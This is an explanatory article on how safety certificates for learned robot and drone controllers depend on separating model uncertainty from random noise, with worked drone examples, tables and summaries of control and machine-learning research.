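# Safe operating domains for learned controllers: how separating model uncertainty from randomness certifies and enlarges them

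## What is a safe operating domain, and which two kinds of uncertainty limit it?

A safe operating domain is the set of states from which a controller has been shown to keep a physical system within its limits. The concept comes from control engineering and matters most for learned controllers, which engineers fit to data or train by trial and error instead of deriving from physics. Such a controller may fly a drone very well in the situations its training covered and crash it in a slightly different one, and nothing in the controller marks where the familiar situations end. Proving safety therefore requires a separate description of how the drone behaves. That description is always incomplete, partly because of ignorance about the drone (model uncertainty), which more data can reduce, and partly because of randomness, which more data cannot reduce. Both shrink the region in which safety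 can be proven, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

### A drone with an unweighed parcel

A delivery drone is carrying an unweighed parcel in gusty wind and must not fly faster than 10 metres per second.

The drone's *state* is the handful of numbers that sum up its present condition, in this case position and velocity. The *input* is the command that the controller may choose, here the horizontal thrust. The *limits* mark off the states that the drone must avoid, such as any speed above 10 m/s. A controller is then a rule that maps the measured state to an input, many times a second. To prove anything about the result, engineers also need a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the present state and input. The real system behaves like this:

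next state = f(state, input) + noise

The function f is the drone's average behaviour, and the noise is whatever makes its motion vary even when the state and thrust are the same. Engineers have only a model of f, and their uncertainty about f is called *epistemic*. Uncertainty about the parcel's weight is epistemic because the weight stays the same throughout the flight and engineers could work it out from a few measured accelerations. Uncertainty about a steady headwind would be epistemic too. Gusts around the average wind are noise, and the uncertainty they cause is called *aleatoric*.

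Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, work through nearly this case: a drone in random wind whose mass could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25 kg. In their model the velocity after a time step of τ seconds is

new velocity = (1 − 0.1τ/m) × velocity + (τ/m) × thrust + noise

where m is the mass, 0.1 a drag coefficient, and the thrust lies between −5 and 5. Their reason for keeping mass and wind apart is practical. Weather records can supply probabilities for the wind, but nothing supplies a probability for each possible mass. So they pick one nominal mass and write the next state as the nominal prediction, plus an "epistemic error" that vanishes if the nominal mass happens to be right, plus the noise.

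When the drone is flying at 9.5 m/s and the learned controller commands full thrust, their equation (with thrust in newtons and a time step of 0.1 seconds) gives a next speed of 9.82 m/s if the drone's mass is 1.25 kg, which is within the limit. If the mass is 0.75 kg, the next speed is 10.04 m/s, which is over the limit even without a gust.

A *safety filter* catches such commands. It sits between the learned controller and the motors, passes the input if it is provably safe, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest input that is. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) defines the filter in much the same way, as one that changes the command as little as possible while keeping the next state inside the safe set with high probability. Suppose that gusts can add up to 0.2 m/s in one step. If nobody has weighed the parcel, the filter has to allow for the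 lightest possible drone and cuts the thrust from 5 to 3.2 newtons. If someone then weighs the parcel and the total mass comes to 1.25 kg, the filter can allow 4.7 newtons. It still has to withhold the last 0.3 newtons because weighing the parcel does not reduce the gusts.

Filters often rely on a *backup controller*, a simple controller, such as "brake and hover", that engineers know to be safe from some starting region. In the experiments of *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) learned its vertical flight controller in the air, with a precomputed safety policy stored in look-up tables as a backup. When a disturbance hit, the vehicle immediately applied the safety policy's action and retreated from the disturbed region. The backup's safety depended on the accuracy of the model used to compute it, so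 the framework also checked during flight whether that model still held. Without this check, the same scenario could end in a loss of safety.

### Why being inside the limits is not enough

A drone can always slow down a little in the next step to stay under a speed limit, but it may not be able to stop before it hits a wall. By the same equation, a drone moving at 10 m/s with full reverse thrust needs about 11 metres to stop if it weighs 1.25 kg and about 6.6 metres if it weighs 0.75 kg. If it is flying towards a wall at that speed and is 5 metres away, it has not yet broken any limit, but no controller can prevent a collision at either weight.

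What engineers need, then, is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, provided a suitable controller is at work. They call this an *invariant set*. For the wall it consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance at the present speed: a drone on the edge of that set can brake fully and stay in it. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, put the general idea in terms of a function h of the state, which is zero or positive wherever the system is within its limits. A controller is safe, on their definition, if h stays at zero or above at every later time from every admissible start. (The literature uses "safe set" rather loosely. For Badings and colleagues it means the limits alone, with no promise that the drone can stay inside them.)

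*Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which a safety filter's success depended on its model of f. The researchers gave a quadrotor a command that made it drop. Without a filter, it left the safe set and hit the floor. A filter that used a simple linear model also failed to keep it in the safe set. The filter succeeded only after the researchers added a correction to the model, learned by several neural networks.

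The safe operating domain is the set of states, or sometimes of states and inputs together, in which someone has proved that the controller, with any filter and backup, keeps the system within its limits. Safety standards use a similar term, *operational design domain*, for the conditions, such as weather or load, under which an automated system may work.

The domain includes only states that have been proved safe, so it can leave out states that are in fact harmless. At 10 m/s, with the parcel unweighed, the domain starts 11 metres from the wall. If the drone is light, every state between 6.6 and 11 metres is harmless in still air, but those states are outside the domain because nobody can prove it. The proof has to cover the whole range of masses, because the light drone is the dangerous one near the speed limit and the heavy drone is the dangerous one near the wall, so no single cautious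 guess is enough. It does this by tracking the *reachable set*, which is all the states the drone could be in after a given number of steps, given the unknown mass and the gusts.

Data can recover the part of the domain lost to model uncertainty. In *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017) have a simulated quadrotor explore uncertain states in a controlled way, so that the region with a safety guarantee grows as the model improves. Expanding the region this way requires an *initial safe set* that engineers can vouch for before any learning.

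If the noise follows a bell curve, a gust of any size is possible, so it may be impossible to guarantee safety against all of them. Modares (2022), in *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty*, therefore uses a weaker notion of invariance. From any start inside the set, the state must be in the set at each later time with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designer accepts.

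### Where the two labels come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, according to TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*. "Epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can settle only the meaning of the word.

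People have long disagreed about what probability measures, and they still do. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) see this disagreement in the split between frequentists, who treat a probability as a long-run frequency, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief. Engineers encountered the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis, where it is the most common way to classify uncertainty, according to *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues, 2013).

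Structural reliability, the study of how likely structures are to fail, shows why the distinction matters. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength, which has a probability of 0.27 per cent if both follow bell curves. That figure covers only the randomness. The averages are estimated from limited samples, and if the true average strength were 45, the same formula would give about 1 per cent. The failure probability is therefore uncertain too, which a single number doesn't show. Li and colleagues complain that engineers still mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations, sometimes without noticing.

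Their other example complicates the distinction above. The wind load on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their model of the randomness is also imperfect. Similarly, the drone's gusts are aleatoric, but ignorance of how strong they tend to be is epistemic, even though it concerns the noise term and not f.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not very firm in nature. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, base it on the modeller's view. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty can therefore be epistemic in one model and aleatory in another.

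For example, if the drone has no wind sensor, two flights from the same state with the same thrust end in different places, and no variable in the state accounts for the difference. Wind is then noise. If engineers fit a sensor and add the measured wind to the state, the function f can include the drone's response to a crosswind, and part of the former noise becomes predictable. The next gust remains unpredictable because the sensor measures only the current wind. The engineers also have to learn how the drone responds to the new variable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that describing a situation with more variables lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. A new sensor might therefore make the certified domain smaller at first.

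Error from a model with the wrong form is hard to classify. The drone's equation has drag growing in proportion to speed, but real air resistance at such speeds grows faster than that. No amount of flight data will correct the equation's form, and the leftover error can look like noise, so some researchers count it as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, since a richer family of models would remove it. Their convention seems better for safety, because this error, unlike a gust, acts in the same direction every time the drone returns to the same speed.

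ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review from a machine-learning conference, goes further and argues that a strict division does harm in many practical tasks, partly because the published definitions contradict each other. PNNL, an American national laboratory, reports a more relaxed view from nuclear risk assessment, that the ambiguity is unimportant if it does not affect the insights on which a decision rests. The ambiguity is less of a problem for control engineers, because they have to fix the state variables, the sensors and the family of models before they can prove anything, and those choices determine which uncertainty belongs to which kind. If they later change the sensors, they have to divide the uncertainty again and redo the proof. It is harder to establish whether data allow them to measure the two parts separately.

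### What a certificate claims

A *certificate* is a proof that, under listed assumptions, the system stays safe when it starts from any state in a given region, either always or with a stated probability. A typical assumption is an *error bound*, a limit on the gap between the model's prediction and the system's true average behaviour.

The safety filter of AL-Sunni and colleagues is a recent example, built for robots whose behaviour may change without warning, as when a gust hits a drone or a car's tyres meet a slippery stretch of road. It holds a large collection of candidate models, scores each by how well it predicted the robot's last few moments of motion, and demands that the command be safe under every model whose score comes close to the best. Their theorem states that the robot then stays in the safe set for ever, if it starts well inside and if several things hold at every step:

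- The collection contains at least one model that is no more optimistic about safety than the truth.
- The tolerance for "close to the best" is wide enough to retain that model.
- Some command exists that satisfies all the retained models at once.
- A sudden change in how the robot behaves does not by itself break one of the intermediate conditions of the proof (this matters only where a command takes more than one step to affect the limit).

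The second condition is troublesome, as AL-Sunni and colleagues acknowledge. The controller cannot compute how wide the tolerance must be unless it keeps every model in the collection, which is very cautious, so they chose the tolerance by experiment. In simulation, with an unknown payload and abrupt reversals of the wind, their quadrotor reached its goal safely from all the random starting points, while the rival methods did so from between 0 and 88 per cent of them. That is good evidence that the filter works under those conditions. It does not show that the assumptions hold for a different drone or a payload outside the collection, so the theorem gives no guarantee in those cases.

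When a system involves randomness, its certificate usually includes two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The *failure probability* is the chance, over the system's own randomness, that it leaves the limits within a stated time. The *confidence level* is the chance, over the data the engineers happened to collect, that the certificate's claim is true. Badings and colleagues give both. They look for a controller that reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with at least a given probability, for any mass within its range. Because they estimate the wind's behaviour from samples, they attach a confidence level to the whole claim. If a system is certified 99 per cent safe at 95 per cent confidence, a gust could still push it outside its limits, and the 99 per cent figure could itself be wrong because the measurements were unrepresentative.

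## Why must a safety certificate treat the two kinds differently?

Model error and noise build up at different rates. An error in the model pushes the system the same way at every step, while random pushes partly cancel, so a prediction that treats them alike can be badly wrong about where the system may end up. More data shrinks only the model error, so an engineer can't tell from a certificate that combines the two how much of the lost safe domain more data could recover.

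### Model error adds up and noise partly cancels

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the position of a drone that is meant to hover on the spot. Two things move it at every step. One is a constant bias b, perhaps from a slightly tilted motor, whose value nobody knows. The other is noise w, which takes a fresh value each time:

next position = position + b + w

Both average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. (For b, this number describes the engineer's ignorance, since the bias itself never changes.) After n steps the bias has moved the drone by n × b, which has a variance of n² × 0.01. The variances of independent pushes simply add up, so the noise contributes n × 0.01. After 100 steps the standard deviation of the position is

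√(100² × 0.01 + 100 × 0.01) = √101 ≈ 10.05

An engineer who treated model uncertainty as noise would start from a total one-step variance of 0.02 and calculate a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02), or about 1.41, after 100 steps. This is too small by a factor of seven.

| Steps | Spread from bias | Spread from noise | True total | Total if both count as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
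| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10.05 | 1.41 |

Both calculations give the same total uncertainty after one step, so testing the model's one-step predictions would not reveal the mistake. If the drone has 5 units of clearance on either side and both uncertainties follow bell curves, the merged calculation gives a 0.04 per cent chance that the drone is beyond that clearance at step 100, when the true chance is 62 per cent.

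The same mistake is common with *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give a predicted value and a variance at every input, with the variance shrinking near data. To look many steps ahead, engineers feed each prediction back into the model, and the usual shortcut treats the model's error at each step as independent of its error at the last. But the true f is one fixed function, and the model's error usually changes little between neighbouring states. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of the system

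next x = 0.95x + θ + noise

first with an unknown θ that stayed constant, then with a θ redrawn at every step. The constant θ produced a much wider spread. By their equation it eventually shifts the state by 20 times its own size, while redrawn values with the same standard deviation produce a spread of only 3.2 times. So the shortcut underestimates the danger even in a system that keeps pulling itself back towards zero.

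Shorter time steps make the error worse, although they normally make a simulation more accurate. The shortcut in effect draws a new force at each step, so the draws cancel out more when there are more steps. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) calculated the effect exactly for a linear system under an unknown constant force. The shortcut multiplies the long-run variance by ah/(2 − ah), where a is the rate at which the system settles and h is the time step. If ah is 0.1, the computed variance is about 5 per cent of the true value, and if ah is 0.01, it is about 0.5 per cent. Ridderbusch and colleagues recover the correct variance by including the correlation between the force and the state it has already influenced.

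Lines (2019), in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, makes the same criticism of PILCO, an algorithm that learns controllers from very few trials. The system has only one true set of dynamics, but PILCO mixes all the possible ones again at every time step. The remedy is to draw one possible model, hold it fixed for a whole simulated run while the noise varies, and then draw another for the next run.

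Noise seems to be less harmful than model uncertainty over long horizons. In the simulations of *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), noise in the motion limited how accurate a one-step model could become but did not make chained predictions diverge any faster.

Merging the two uncertainties can also make the estimate too cautious. If the engineer in the hovering example treats both as constant biases, the calculated spread after 100 steps is 14.1 instead of 10.05. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns of similarly inflated variances when noise and model uncertainty are propagated together through a long prediction. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) gives an example of excessive caution in a simulated steering task. A standard method that estimates uncertainty one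 step at a time overestimated it so much that, three seconds in, the collision-free zone for the third predicted step vanished, leaving the controller with no admissible command. A fixed safety factor is therefore a poor way to correct a merged estimate, because the engineer may not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### What each kind costs in certified states

A working controller measures the state at every step and pushes back, so the spread need not keep growing as it did for the hovering drone. Uncertainty then has a different cost. There are states from which the controller can no longer be sure of pushing back hard enough, and the certificate has to leave them out. Take the system

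next x = 1.2x + u + d + w

which drifts away from zero by 20 per cent per step if left alone. The controller chooses u between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise w is at most 0.1 in either direction, and d is a constant force. The engineers' best estimate of d is zero, with an error of at most e. (The drone with the unweighed parcel is a similar case, with its mass in the role of d.)

The aim is to find the largest r for which the interval from −r to r is invariant. The hardest case is at the edge, x = r, with the force and the noise both pushing outwards. The controller pushes back with all it has, and the next state must still be inside:

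1.2r − 0.5 + e + 0.1 ≤ r

This rearranges to 0.2r ≤ 0.4 − e, or r ≤ 2 − 5e. The other edge is a mirror image.

If e is 0.2, the system is safe up to 1.0 on either side of zero. Halving the error extends that limit to 1.5, and knowing d exactly extends it to 2.0. If there were also no noise, the limit would be 2.5. Of the 1.5 lost at e = 0.2, more data can recover only the 1.0 due to uncertainty about d, because the other 0.5 is due to noise.

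The interval is shorter because the force is unknown. If measurements show that d is exactly 0.1, the interval shifts to between −2.5 and 1.5 but is as long as it would be with d exactly zero. The controller has less room on the side the force pushes towards and more on the other.

The formula stops working at an e of about 0.32. At that point r is 0.42, and force and noise together can move the state from zero by 0.42 in a single step. With any larger error, no invariant interval exists. A poor model can therefore leave engineers with no certified domain, and so no safe place to start collecting data.

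### A probability inside a confidence level

Too much noise can have the same effect. If w could exceed 0.42, no interval would be invariant even for someone who knew d exactly. Engineers then have to settle for a small failure probability ε. Since they estimate it from limited data, they also need a confidence level, 1 − δ, and the guarantee takes a nested form:

P_data [ P_noise (the system leaves its limits) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

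With confidence at least 1 − δ over the data, the failure probability over the noise is at most ε. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) assume that neither f nor the noise distribution is known. They interpret the confidence 1 − δ as a frequency over repeated runs. If engineers ran the whole procedure many times, with new data each time, at most a fraction δ of the runs would give a false bound.

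A single probability would not distinguish occasional failures from the failure of a whole fleet. Take ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent. If a false certificate might mean certain failure, the overall chance of failure is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 6 per cent. That figure could describe a fleet in which every drone fails on 6 per cent of its flights. It could also describe a fleet that is probably safe but has a 5 per cent chance of relying on a wrong model, in which case every drone fails on every flight. Whoever is responsible for the fleet would want to know which, because a wrong model stays wrong from one flight to the next, just as the bias did from step to step.

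The two levels also differ in how hard they are to tighten. *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024) certified some simulated systems as more than 99 per cent safe, with a δ of one in a billion. Tightening δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand added 7 per cent to the computing time for a simple linear system and 0.7 per cent for a pendulum. But the noise sets a floor on the failure probability that no amount of data can lower.

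*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) gives a nested guarantee for a fixed number of steps. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) extend it to all future time in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They assume that f is known, that the noise has known bounds, and that it can come arbitrarily close to any value within them. They then prove that a system has any chance of staying safe forever only if its limits contain a set that is invariant under every possible noise value. So they first compute such a set from the bounds alone, then use noise samples to certify other starting states from which the system will probably reach that set without leaving the limits. The samples do not measure error in f, so the confidence level covers only ignorance of the noise distribution.

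Risk analysts often simulate the two kinds of uncertainty in nested loops. In a PNNL study of the pressure at which corroding welds fail, the outer loop drew values for the epistemic uncertainties, and for each draw the inner loop varied the aleatory ones. Each inner loop yields a failure probability, and the outer loop shows how far off that probability might be. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that this separation can lead analysts to misread the upper and lower bounds on the estimated probabilities. The warning is fair, because moving an uncertainty from one loop to the other changes the width of those bounds even though the system being studied stays the same.

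### One number hides the remedy

Suppose two systems follow the equation for x above. In the first, the model error is at most 0.2 and the noise at most 0.1. In the second, the engineers know d exactly, but the noise can reach 0.3. The total is 0.3 in both, so both have a certified interval of 1.0 on either side. More measurements could double the first system's interval but would not enlarge the second's.

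*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, recommends comparing the two kinds before spending any money. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, more samples are the better investment, and if aleatoric uncertainty dominates, measuring additional variables is more promising. For control, this would mean adding a sensor, which does not always help much. Suppose a sensor measures w just before the controller acts. At x = 2 the controller is already pushing with full force, so knowing about an outward gust in advance doesn't help it. The sensor does admit states up to 2.17, but only when the gust pushes inwards. Raising the controller's maximum force from 0.5 to 0.6 would extend the interval to 2.5 in all conditions.

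When engineers cannot collect data straight away, they can restrict operation, which *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists beside information gathering as a response to epistemic uncertainty. Slowing down is one way to do it. It works because model uncertainty often depends on what the controller does. For the linear systems in *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026), the epistemic part of the prediction error varies with the chosen input and the noise does not. A drone can avoid fast manoeuvres that its model describes poorly, but it has to fly through the same gusts either way. (Lower speed may still help against gusts, by leaving more room to brake.)

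Exploration also requires separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observes that practical learning algorithms average over both kinds and optimise the expected result, which he argues fails in many situations. His own algorithms add an imaginary second controller that can alter the model's predictions, but only as far as the epistemic uncertainty allows. Because they do not average over the plausible models, they can use this controller in two ways. They have it pick the most favourable plausible model to find out where exploring might be worthwhile, and the worst one to learn a safe backup controller.

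Merging the two kinds of uncertainty is still current practice. The driving system in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) estimates the two variances separately, then adds them into a total uncertainty. A controller given only that total could not tell an unfamiliar junction from a familiar one with erratic drivers.

### A robot arm with two alarms

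*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of separate responses. A simulated Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints, had to grasp and lift a cube. The team added noise to the arm's sensor readings, doubled the cube's mass, or did both at once.

One alarm, which they call aleatoric, measures how far the current readings lie from those recorded in normal operation. When it goes off, the system cleans the readings by averaging five fresh ones. The other alarm, which they call epistemic, compares the arm's actual motion with the prediction of five neural networks, trained to ignore sensor noise. When that goes off, the system weakens the arm's commands by 30 per cent. A rival "merged" controller had the same two alarms but applied both remedies whenever either went off. These are the success rates in per cent, over 1,000 attempts for each entry:

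| Controller | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Double mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always cleans readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always weakens commands | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Merged alarms | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate alarms | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Applying the wrong remedy, by weakening the commands under sensor noise or cleaning good readings when the cube was heavy, made the arm perform worse than no intervention did. With the heavy cube, even the merged controller did slightly worse than the unmodified one. That gap of 2.3 points over 1,000 attempts could be chance, but Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap with a smaller increase in mass and with two changes in friction. The alarms were fairly specific. Under sensor noise, the first went off on 85.2 per cent of time steps and the second on 1.8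 per cent.

The two disturbances correspond reasonably well to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The doubled mass is fixed, and practice with the heavy cube would correct the model's error about it. The sensor noise changes randomly with every reading and averages out.

The alarms match the two kinds of uncertainty more loosely. The "aleatoric" alarm responds to anything unusual in the readings, so an unfamiliar pose could set it off even with perfect sensors, although that uncertainty would be epistemic. It also doesn't respond to noise that was already present in normal operation. The "epistemic" alarm would respond to a hard random knock as well as to a wrong model. It goes off only after the arm has moved unexpectedly, whereas a certificate has to account for epistemic uncertainty beforehand.

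The noise also differs from gusts because it affects what the robot reads, not how it moves. The system can reduce it by averaging, so it would count as epistemic here by the criterion of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. But the averaging requires the simulator's true state, which no physical robot can access, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using a filter or a learned noise remover instead. The merged controller had the same access, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates may not carry over to hardware. The study counted lifted cubes and did not certify safety, so it supports responding to the two kinds separately more than it supports giving them separate terms in a proof.

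### When one number is enough

Merging the two kinds of uncertainty is simpler, and over a single step it loses no accuracy, as the first row of the hovering table shows. Many safety filters look only one step ahead and rely on an invariant set for later steps, so a single bound on the next state is enough for them. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) provides such a bound, a region that contains the next state with a chosen probability, whatever the mix of model error and noise.

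The guarantee extends to several steps only for systems simpler than the simulated robot in the paper's main experiment, which builds up a lot of momentum. Under a baseline that ignored model error, the robot gained so much speed that later collisions became inevitable, while under the calibrated method it took turns more safely. Even a correct region for the next step cannot rule out such collisions, according to the paper.

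Another reason to merge the two kinds is that it takes less computation. If engineers treat every step's error as independent, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps predicted. It grows with the square of that number under the correction of Hewing and colleagues, and with the cube under exact sampling. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, likewise finds that sampling whole trajectories takes a great deal of computation over long horizons, and lists approximations that take less. A controller that replans many times a second may not have time to run even those approximations.

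Engineers can often use the method applied to the interval above, which adds the bound on the model error to the bound on the noise and assumes the worst at every step. It takes little computation and never underestimates the danger if both bounds are correct. However, it certifies a smaller domain than it could, because it ignores the tendency of noise to cancel out. If the engineers also record the two bounds separately, they can still see how much of the domain more data would recover.

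## How are the two kinds told apart in data, and how well does it work?

The simplest way to separate model uncertainty from noise is to repeat a measurement. If engineers could put a drone in the same state with the same thrust a hundred times, they could estimate f at that point from the average outcome, and the noise from the scatter around it. But a drone almost never returns to exactly the same state, so engineers use statistical models that pool measurements from neighbouring states. The separation then depends on the models' assumptions about how f changes between those states. In tests where researchers know the right answers, the usual methods estimate noise fairly well and model uncertainty less well. Their most dangerous failure is mistaking model error for noise.

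### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how similar f is at different inputs, where an input is a state and a command together. The assumption is expressed as a function k(x, x′), called the kernel, which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). The covariance is high for neighbouring inputs and close to zero for distant ones.

Suppose engineers have measured n outcomes, y, each with noise variance σ². Let K be the table of covariances between the measured inputs, and k(x) the list of covariances between a new input x and the measured ones. If the prior average of f is zero, then after the measurements

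posterior mean at x = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value minus whatever the measurements have taught. This posterior variance is the epistemic part and σ² is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the next measurement is their sum.

The split is easiest to see when all n measurements are taken at one point. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the posterior variance at that point is 1/(1 + 25n), and the posterior mean is the average measurement multiplied by 25n/(1 + 25n).

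| Measurements | Model variance | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.04 | 1.0400 |
| 1 | 0.0385 | 0.04 | 0.0785 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.04 | 0.0440 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.0404 |

After one measurement the two kinds are about equal, and after 100 almost everything left is noise.

The measurements reduce the model variance less at other points, so the drone has to fly near a region to collect useful data about it. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale that the engineers choose or fit. At a distance of ℓ from the measured point, the covariance is 0.61, so repeating the measurement can never reduce the model variance there below 1 − 0.61², or about 0.63.

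Noise also slows learning. If the noise variance were 0.4 instead of 0.04, one measurement would leave a model variance of 0.29 instead of 0.038. Noisy states therefore also tend to be poorly known, so high estimates of both uncertainties at the same state don't necessarily mean that the estimator has failed to separate them.

The formula for the posterior variance uses the locations of the measurements but not their values y, so surprising measurements do not widen the variance, even if f is much less smooth than the kernel assumes. The values do affect the variance indirectly when engineers fit σ² and ℓ to the data. But with sparse data, a rapidly changing f with little noise and a smooth f with a lot of noise can explain the same measurements about equally well.

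Gaussian processes can distinguish model uncertainty from randomness, but Das, Umlauft and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning based Uncertainty Decomposition for Real-time Control* that these models cope poorly with large datasets and that the faster approximations can distort the variance. The time to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

### Probabilistic ensembles

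Neural networks handle large datasets more easily. A *probabilistic ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a predicted mean μ(x) and a predicted noise variance s²(x). Nobody tells it what the noise is. Training minimises, on average over the measurements,

½ ln s²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2s²(x)

The first term penalises a large predicted variance, while the second penalises misses, but less heavily when that variance is large. For misses of a given typical size, the sum is lowest when s² equals the average squared miss. Because s² depends on x, the network can learn noise that varies with the state, such as gusts that are stronger near buildings.

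The law of total variance then gives the split, which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe as the most common one for predicting numerical quantities:

total variance = average of the predicted noise variances + variance of the predicted means

Suppose three networks predict the drone's next speed as 9.6, 9.8 and 10.0 m/s, with noise variances of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The average noise variance is 0.04. The predictions differ from their average by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so their variance is 0.027, and the total variance is 0.067. If more flights bring the predictions to 9.79, 9.80 and 9.81, their variance falls almost to zero, while the average noise variance stays at about 0.04.

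Running several networks takes time, and some robots update their commands up to 1,000 times a second. Das and colleagues therefore use a single network that also predicts the noise, and they detect missing data with a classifier instead of by disagreement between networks. To train the classifier, they scatter artificial points around each real measurement, keeping them closer where the learned function is steep. They then replace the artificial points nearest to the data with real ones, and train the classifier to output 0 at the real points and 1 at the remaining artificial ones.

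In the simulated quadcopter, the system is more likely to record a new measurement when the detector's output is higher, and the controller corrects deviations from the planned path harder when the predicted noise is higher. The detector is suited to deciding when to measure, but its output only indicates whether there are data nearby. An output of 0.8 does not convert into an error in metres per second, so it cannot serve as an error bound in a proof.

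### Two methods designed for control

In *DADEE*, Ataei and Dhiman (2024) found that one family of estimators fails near the training data and another fails far from it. An ensemble without a noise output gives sensible uncertainty estimates far from the data, but where data is plentiful its members' predictions converge and the estimate shrinks towards zero, even though the noise remains. A network trained to predict the size of the model's errors does well near the data but underestimates uncertainty elsewhere, because it wasn't trained on errors from those regions.

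DADEE combines the two:

1. Train several networks, each with a penalty for straying from its own random "anchor" weights. Where there are no data to overrule the anchors, the networks disagree.
2. Average their predictions and record the squared error at every training point.
3. Train another network to predict that squared error from the input.
4. Add its output to the variance of the ensemble's predictions.

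Ataei and Dhiman tested the methods on a one-dimensional curve with constant noise. They left a gap in the middle of the training data and also tested beyond both ends. They measured calibration error, which is zero if, for every p, p% of the outcomes fall below the method's predicted pth percentile.

| Method | Near the data | Away from the data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 | 0.097 |
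| Anchored ensemble alone | 0.491 | 0.196 | 0.371 |
| Error prediction alone | 0.067 | 0.238 | 0.133 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.069 |

The anchored ensemble had no noise output, so its poor result near the data is to be expected. A fairer baseline, which added a network trained with the formula above, had an overall error of 0.150, still about twice DADEE's.

A simulated wheeled robot then circled a couch in a room while learning its own dynamics. A safety condition required the expected margin to exceed a multiple of the total standard deviation. At the strictest setting, the robot using DADEE failed on 0.3 per cent of the steps where the condition was active, compared with 0.4 per cent for the anchored ensemble, 0.9 per cent for error prediction and 24.2 per cent when the controller ignored uncertainty. At two of the looser settings, the anchored ensemble did slightly better than DADEE.

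The result supports measuring both kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that separating them helps, because the safety condition used only their sum. In the simulation, when no command satisfied the condition, the system retrained the model. If that failed, it scaled the uncertainty until some command passed, which removes the protection when the robot most needs it.

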